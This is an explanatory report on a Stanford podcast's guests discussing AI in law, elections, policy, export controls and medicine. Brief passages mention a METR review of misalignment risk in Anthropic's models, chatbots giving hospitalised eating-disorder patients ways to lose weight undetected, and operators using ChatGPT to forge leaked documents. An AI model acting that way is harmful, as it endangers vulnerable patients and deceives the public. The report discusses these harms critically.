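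Some paralegals learned to use AI well. But when they tried to take on harder work, attorneys two or three years into their careers complained that the paralegals were intruding and didn't want them in the room. The firm had redesigned the paralegals' job without considering the junior attorneys' job. Karunakaran proposed redesigning the two roles together, so that junior attorneys also move up to more complex work. Altman pointed out that the junior attorneys might then threaten the partners.

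Managers in two of the firm's divisions also presented the tool differently. In one, they described it as a way to work faster, and staff gave up on it after it produced a wrong contract clause or two. In the other, they described it as a way to do more interesting work, and the paralegals tried to understand why it made mistakes and shared what they learned. Karunakaran's team saw a similar pattern in advertising agencies. The managers' message may have mattered, but the comparison doesn't prove that it caused the difference. Karunakaran gave no participant numbers or performance measurements, and the two divisions may have differed in other ways, such as how well managers treated people.

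Karunakaran warned that AI can raise productivity while workers lose skills or fail to learn new ones, leaving nobody to train the next generation. He based this on the history of industrial automation and other research, including Matthew Beane's book *The Skill Code*, not on results from the law firm. He recommended giving staff paid time to experiment and replacing generic training videos with practice on their own tasks. Someone who negotiates with suppliers, for example, could learn by using a negotiation chatbot.

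The legal profession now has the problem he described. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reports that AI is removing some of the entry-level work that young lawyers learn from. The tool may therefore have been a bigger threat to junior attorneys than the paralegals they guarded their work against. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told Axios that firms building their lawyers' knowledge into AI could be preparing for a world with fewer human lawyers.

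### Deepfakes and the truth

Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor who studies elections, thought that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) had done little damage in 2024. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI and democracy*, released that December, he said that countries with more than four billion people had held elections and that people had made millions of pieces of synthetic media. But most of these reached few people, and he saw little sign that they had changed votes. He thought that politicians dismissing true evidence as fake was more common and more harmful.

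Altman wondered whether a more sceptical public might be good. Persily disagreed, because most of the information people encounter is true. If people doubt all of it, they find it harder to make decisions, politicians can lie more easily, and each group retreats to sources that only it trusts.

A later incident fits his concern. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had said a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI-generated, after his staff had indicated it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

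The evidence on fakes is more mixed. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) describes Iranian operators whose AI-written social media comments seemed to attract little attention, much as Persily would have expected. But Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. To a voter, denying a forgery looks much like denying a genuine leak, so successful fakes also worsen the other problem Persily describes. Neither case shows how many votes changed, if any.

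Chuck Eesley, who studies entrepreneurship at Stanford, explains in Stanford Engineering's *The future of entrepreneurship* (February 2026) that many misinformation sites are small businesses with no interest in politics. They publish whatever attracts readers, and algorithms place ads there because the readers are cheap to reach. Eesley and his colleagues found that about 80% of companies advertised on such sites, but only about 20% of the executives they surveyed thought their own company did. In an experiment with gift cards, consumers who learned where a brand advertised gave up about a third of the card's value to avoid that brand. Eesley therefore wants platforms to tell advertisers and customers where ads appear, much as food labels list ingredients, so that nobody has to decide what is true.

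### Who should check AI companies?

Persily supported rules on AI in political advertising and on voice cloning, but doubted that governments had enough experts to enforce anything more ambitious. The European Union had spent years drafting its AI Act, then had to add rules for language models when ChatGPT came out. He preferred private auditors, whom AI companies would pay and the state would regulate, as in finance. He admitted that conflicts of interest are always a problem with this arrangement, but said it would at least stop companies "checking their own homework".

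Europe has since amended its law to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay is consistent with Persily's doubts, although Europe may have had reasons other than a lack of experts.

He was more hopeful about AI's use inside government. Veterans and people claiming social security wait in long queues for decisions, and he thought AI could give a first opinion if claimants could always appeal to a human. He was less ready to trust it with legal research, where it invented cases, and said it had not yet written an A exam in his election law class. By July 2026 another guest, the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, was saying "AI is good at law". Law professors in his study preferred AI's answers to student questions over their colleagues' three-quarters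 of the time, according to Stanford Engineering. That is impressive, but a benefits decision also has to be correct, and the professors' preference doesn't establish that AI's answers were.

### A race with China

Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state who directs Stanford's Hoover Institution, was the guest on the 300th episode in November 2025. The summary in Stanford Engineering's *The future of emerging technologies* includes the line "We are in a race that we must win", which is close to her view. Her own phrase was "run hard and run fast", with a "light touch" on regulation. She argued that some mistakes will happen anyway, and that it is better for them to happen in a democracy, where Congress holds hearings and reporters investigate, than in China, where the government would hide them.

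That argument works only if Congress and reporters can find out what went wrong, and falling scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that this is getting harder. The argument also works better for mistakes that a country can correct afterwards. Meanwhile, American policy has become stricter. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

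Rice herself said export controls are "only good for a little while" against China, and recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model had astonished national security officials but not computer scientists. She cared more about electricity supply, university research, immigration for talented students and getting American models adopted abroad. The United States had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its closest allies' 5G networks, she said, but lost much of the rest of the world to it.

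Eesley's research suggests a reason the controls might wear off. When Washington restricted chip exports, Chinese venture capital firms put more money into the restricted technologies, and Chinese start-ups gained customers who could no longer buy American products. The CHIPS Act, which set aside nearly $53 billion to subsidise chipmaking in the United States, produced only a small and brief rise in venture investment there. Eesley called this early-stage work.

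An older case supports him. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses, comparing firms that imported restricted goods with firms whose imports narrowly escaped the rule. The affected Chinese firms increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. Studies of firms that Washington has blacklisted individually are less consistent, with some finding more patents and others fewer.

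More investment doesn't necessarily produce competitive chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a former US official argues that the controls are working and that Huawei can't catch up with the American chipmaker Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. But DeepSeek now runs substantial live traffic on Huawei chips, according to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026). The controls seem to have given the United States more time and China a stronger reason to do without American chips. Rice's and Eesley's views on this are closer than the talk of a race suggests.

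### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Persily said the most about misuse. He called the spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse images perhaps the clearest social harm of the first year after ChatGPT, and blamed it on open image models. He also said that powerful open models could reach hostile governments, terrorists and criminals, and that whether to accept that risk was perhaps the biggest question in AI policy. These risks weigh against Athey's case for open models.

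None of these guests examines how people might lose control of AI. Altman mentioned warnings of an "AI rebellion" when he introduced Etchemendy, but Etchemendy talked about jobs, bias and surveillance instead. Athey, Mahoney, Karunakaran and Eesley don't bring up loss of control, and it isn't in the published account of the 2017 taping.

Li mentioned extinction only to dismiss it as science fiction. By her own standard, measurement should decide whether the risk is real, and researchers have started to measure it. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and it found the company's report far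 from adequate for ruling misalignment out. The review doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it does show that the risk can be studied scientifically.

Rice came closest to answering the question during the quick round at the end of her episode. Asked what the future would look like if all went well, she said human beings are "pretty special" and "still wanna be in charge". Altman then asked what degree she would choose if she were starting over.

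## What do clinicians say about AI in medicine, and what does Altman think?

Most of the doctors who discuss AI on the programme work in understaffed fields and hope AI will help the staff there reach more patients. Their evidence ranges from a study of 15,628 doctors' notes to impressions from a single hospital ward.

### Paperwork in primary care

Steven Lin, a family doctor who heads general primary care at Stanford, came on the programme in August 2022. Primary care makes up 52% of all care in the United States, according to Stanford Engineering's *How to put AI tools into the hands of primary care physicians*, but little AI innovation has reached it. Lin wanted AI to take over clerical work, which costs the health system billions of dollars a year and leaves doctors less time with patients. "Faculty were leaving us left and right," he says in Stanford Department of Medicine's *Unleashing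 the Power of AI in Primary Care*. In 2019 he founded a team to bring AI into primary care.

In December 2023, Lin said that only 3% of the AI tools the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved were for primary care, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Is There a Lack of Focus on Primary Care in AI R&D?* (2024). More than half were for radiology and 20% for cardiology. Radiology probably leads because scans are already digital files and doctors often have a narrow question about them, such as whether a lung has a tumour. Family doctors, by contrast, can be asked about almost any problem.

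Lin (2023) writes in *Advancing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for the Future of Primary Care* that 90% of medical AI models never go into use and that 97% of the approved tools never undergo a prospective evaluation, a test that researchers plan in advance and run on new patients. Without one, a hospital may know how a tool performed on old records but not whether it helps current patients.

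AI scribes, a kind of clerical tool, have since reached Stanford's clinics. They turn the conversation between doctor and patient into draft notes. Scientific American's *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening* interviews a Stanford primary care doctor who adopted such tools early. Doctors still have to check the drafts, since a model can hallucinate symptoms. A clinic may also use the saved time for more appointments, which would help its waiting list but not give any patient a longer visit. Lin discussed AI's limits as a remedy for primary care's problems in NEJM's *Can AI Solve Primary Care?* (2025).

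### Heart disease in scans and eye photographs

Mike McConnell, a Stanford cardiologist, wants doctors to handle heart disease like cancer, by finding it early and treating it aggressively. In *The future of coronary heart disease*, a February 2026 episode from Stanford Engineering, he explains that growths called plaques form in the heart's arteries, which are about a tenth of an inch wide. The plaques collect calcium as they age, and a CT scan can detect the calcium in 30 seconds. A treadmill test detects only arteries that have already narrowed a lot, so a patient can pass one and have a heart attack the next day.

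AI can look for this calcium in chest scans that patients had for another reason, such as pneumonia, and flag it. McConnell said that when colleagues at Stanford told patients and their doctors about such findings, over half of the patients started preventive treatment within six months, and over 90% stayed on it. He didn't say how many similar patients start treatment without a warning, and the figures don't show whether treatment prevented heart attacks. But he described statins, the usual drugs for lowering cholesterol, as cheap and very safe, so it's reasonable to expect some benefit.

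McConnell's other example is a model that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from a photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye. He worked on this at Google, which published its first results about eight years ago. After training on thousands of photographs, the model could tell men from women more than 90% of the time, which astonished eye specialists who had looked at retinas for their whole careers. Some of what the model uses does make sense to doctors. When the researchers trained it on blood pressure and highlighted the pixels that mattered most, the highlights showed the blood vessels. Doctors have known for 60 years that heart disease narrows the small arteries in the retina and widens the veins.

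Recognising a patient's sex doesn't show that the model can find heart disease, and McConnell gave no accuracy figure for that. The figure matters because he wants to use the test on a huge scale. He said that about 100 million people go for eye exams, more than have a yearly check-up, and that about one in three men has calcium in his heart arteries by 50. Among 900 men of that age, 300 would have it. If the eye test caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of the others (both rates are made up), it would send 360 men for a CT scan, 120 of them needlessly. It would also miss 60 men with diseased arteries, who might go home with the same false reassurance that McConnell dislikes in treadmill tests.

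When McConnell and his colleagues pitched the idea at a cardiology conference, the audience complained that there weren't enough doctors to see all these new patients. McConnell accepts this but thinks people should still learn that they are at risk. He also warned of over-testing, over-treatment and companies that promise more than the science supports. He has a stake in the field himself. He mentioned on the show that he works with a start-up on retinal imaging, and Stanford Medicine has listed him as chief health officer of Toku, a retinal imaging company.

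He was most excited about AI that reads the health records on a person's phone. It could point out early signs of diabetes that never seemed serious enough for the doctor to mention, or the lack of a recent blood pressure reading. Patients would still need a doctor for many of the tests and drugs that followed.

### Reading doctors' notes

Yair Bannett, a Stanford paediatrician, uses AI to check doctors' work. He studies attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in young children. For four- and five-year-olds, American guidelines recommend six months of behavioural treatment before any drug. This mostly means training parents to reward good behaviour and keep to predictable routines.

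Doctors record most of their advice in free text, which makes it hard to check whether they follow the guidelines. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of ADHD*, from January 2026, Bannett says his team now uses language models to determine from these notes whether the doctor recommended behavioural treatment or went straight to medication. He spoke of "great success" but gave no figures.

*ADHD drugs are being prescribed too quickly to preschoolers* (Digitale, 2025) describes the largest of his published studies, which covered 9,708 children aged three to five with ADHD, all patients of eight American health networks. Doctors prescribed medication to 42.2% of them within a month of diagnosis. The researchers calculated this from the dates of diagnoses and prescriptions, but they had no data on referrals to behavioural therapy, so the study doesn't show how many families also heard about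 therapy.

Digitale's *ADHD treatment gap* reports that among 192 four- and five-year-olds with ADHD or its symptoms, doctors recommended behaviour therapy for only 11%. Bannett's team later had paediatricians read the first-visit notes of 423 children aged four to six, and they found a recommendation for 30.5%. This count included advice or a handout from the doctor as well as referrals, which may explain part of the difference. The team then trained a fairly small language model to find the same recommendations. On 127 notes held out for testing, the model found 72% of the recommendations, and 84% of those it flagged were correct.

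A newer model did better on an easier question. *AI may help researchers with medical chart review, Stanford Medicine study finds* (Digitale, 2024) describes how the team used it to check whether doctors asked about side effects in the first three months of a new ADHD drug. The patients were 1,201 children aged 6 to 11. Researchers labelled 501 notes by hand, trained the model on 411 of them and checked it on the other 90. In a further test on 363 notes, it classified about 90% correctly. They then ran it on all 15,628 notes, a job that would have taken a person more than seven months.

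The researchers found that some practices often asked about side effects by phone and others didn't. Doctors also asked less often about non-stimulant drugs than about stimulants such as Ritalin. The model's output didn't show why, so the researchers asked the paediatricians, who said they had more experience with the side effects of stimulants.

Altman suggested on the show that doctors could receive tactful feedback based on such results, and Bannett agreed, as long as it wasn't punitive. Errors matter more in feedback to individual doctors than in comparisons of whole practices, where many of them may cancel out. If the model is wrong about 10% of the time, it misjudged roughly 1,560 of the 15,628 notes. For a doctor with 20 notes, it would misjudge about two, and the doctor might get a reminder to ask a question that he or she had already asked.

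Feedback also helps doctors only when they can act on it. Paediatricians have told Bannett that they prescribe drugs because they have nowhere to send families for behavioural training. He recommends free or cheap online courses for parents, which a doctor can suggest even in a town without a therapist.

Bannett also worries that models learn from records of unequal care. In his study of preschoolers, doctors prescribed medication early to Asian children at about half the rate for white children. Since early medication goes against the guidelines, the lower rate may not have harmed the Asian children. But a model trained on these records to suggest when to start treatment could repeat the difference even if no one intended it.

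### Coaching and emotional support

James Landay, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford HAI, has built GPT Coach, a fitness coach for people who can't afford a human one. He described it in November 2024, in Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI coaching*. GPT Coach interviews users about what has worked for them before and what got in the way, such as having to take a child to preschool. It uses their answers and three months of data from a phone or watch to help them draw up a fitness plan. Landay's team gave the language model a manual from coaching experts at Stanford's medical school. They also divided the work among several "agents", each with its own task, to keep the interview on track.

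Landay said people who tried the coaching system in the laboratory were "blown away". But it had only reproduced a first meeting with a coach, and he had not yet tested whether anyone exercised more afterwards. He planned a three-week trial to find bugs, then a study of three to six months with a comparison group. He had seen encouragement backfire in an earlier study. One participant drove past another who was walking up a hill and asked why she bothered, since walking on flat ground would earn her the same credit.

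Landay had stronger evidence for his teaching software, which sends children outdoors. In one story, a moon goddess replies to what they write about the planets and global warming, and children who had written almost nothing wrote more. His team tested the children before the activity, right after it and a few weeks later, and found that they had learned from it. In a newer program, ACORN, a language model makes up a different story for each child. Its gains were the largest Landay had measured in education, but the activity lasted about an hour, so it's too early to know the software's effect over a school year.

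Landay also warned that AI systems can affect people who never use them. Software designers usually consult users, he said, but when a doctor uses AI to decide who gets lifesaving care, the patient has more at stake than the doctor. He wants designers to consult the surrounding community as well, and to think about what happens to society if everyone adopts the system.

Teenagers are turning to AI for support before long studies have been done. Jennifer Derenne, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats eating disorders, said in February 2026 that some young people prefer ChatGPT or a similar chatbot as their main therapist. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of eating disorders*, she explains that they can type in a question and get advice at once, while she might see them only on Wednesday afternoons. She supports asking a chatbot for a calming exercise during a panic attack at three in the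 morning.

But patients in hospital have also asked chatbots how to lose weight without their medical team noticing, and the chatbots have given them ideas. Derenne also mentioned widely reported cases of teenagers who asked about suicide. Her evidence comes from her own patients and the news, so it shows that these harms happen but not how often. She wants a human involved in any psychiatric emergency or when a patient's physical health is in danger. She wants to know what her patients ask, so she has them show her and tries not to judge.

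Her rule is easy to apply when a patient openly asks how to cheat. But an eating disorder can also emerge gradually, through many questions about food or exercise that each look harmless. In slides from April 2026, CAIML warns that even apps built for mental health consistently miss early signs of eating disorders over a long conversation. An AI fitness coach could have the same problem. Derenne says patients sometimes exercise in secret before their doctors allow it, and a program that asks only about their goals and obstacles might help them do it.

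### Altman's own views

Altman called himself an "AI optimist" in an interview on Think Fast, Talk Smart, a podcast about communication from Stanford's business school (Abrahams and Altman, 2024). The episode came out on 27 August 2024. Matt Abrahams, the host, had been a guest on Altman's own show earlier on the day they recorded it.

Altman's favourite story there was about a grant proposal to the National Institutes of Health. He gave a language model his one-page summary and asked for its strengths and weaknesses. He thought the model's criticism, that he seemed to rely too heavily on past achievements, was "absolutely right". He now uses AI as a "prehuman screen" and corrects a draft before showing it to a colleague. This probably works well for him because he has won many grants and can tell good criticism from bad, which a student writing a first proposal may find harder.

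He also argued that people with something to say needn't fear that AI will replace them, because it should "amplify and improve" their message. Three months later, introducing Landay's work with children, he suggested that language models might not be the end of writing as we know it. His argument suits a scientist, who writes to explain his own research. But people who write for clients could still be replaced, because a client with plenty to say may let AI do the writing.

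Altman told Abrahams that unfairness is a problem with AI but existed before it, and that AI deserves some credit for exposing it. Bannett's research partly supports him, since a model that reads thousands of notes can reveal gaps in care that no one would find by hand. But if a hospital installs a biased system and never compares its results for different groups of patients, the unfairness will go unnoticed because the system's recommendations will seem neutral.

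Altman shares fewer of his own opinions when he is the host, and he sometimes says things that sound like opinions to get the guest to talk. For example, he asked McConnell why he wasn't worried about "pseudo cardiologists" in people's phones, and asked Derenne how she would answer a teenager who accused her of being jealous of ChatGPT. He was speaking for himself when he called it "shocking" that young people might prefer a chatbot as a therapist. In February 2026 he also said that giving patients some of the doctor's influence "might not be a bad thing", and imagined a retailer like Costco offering heart screening once researchers have validated it.

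Altman's optimism shows most when he sums up. After Landay explained that the fitness coach could so far manage only a first meeting, Altman told listeners that such coaches "seem to work". When Landay described the results of ACORN, Altman said, "So this is working," but Landay pointed out how short the activity had been.

Altman has long been concerned about fairness, and in 2015 he wrote a short essay in *Nature* on sharing AI's medical benefits fairly. But when McConnell warned that expensive health programmes could widen existing gaps, Altman moved on to ask him which products he was most hopeful about. He also didn't ask McConnell or Landay about privacy, although one wants AI to read people's health records and the other collects months of data from their phones. The programme had covered medical privacy in a separate episode in October 2022.

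In his conversations with McConnell, Bannett, Landay and Derenne, Altman took no position on regulating AI and didn't bring up its long-term risks. But he had testified to the Senate about AI in health care a few months before the three most recent of those conversations. When Abrahams asked what excited him about the future, he said young people, and advised anyone who felt gloomy to help with admissions or hiring.
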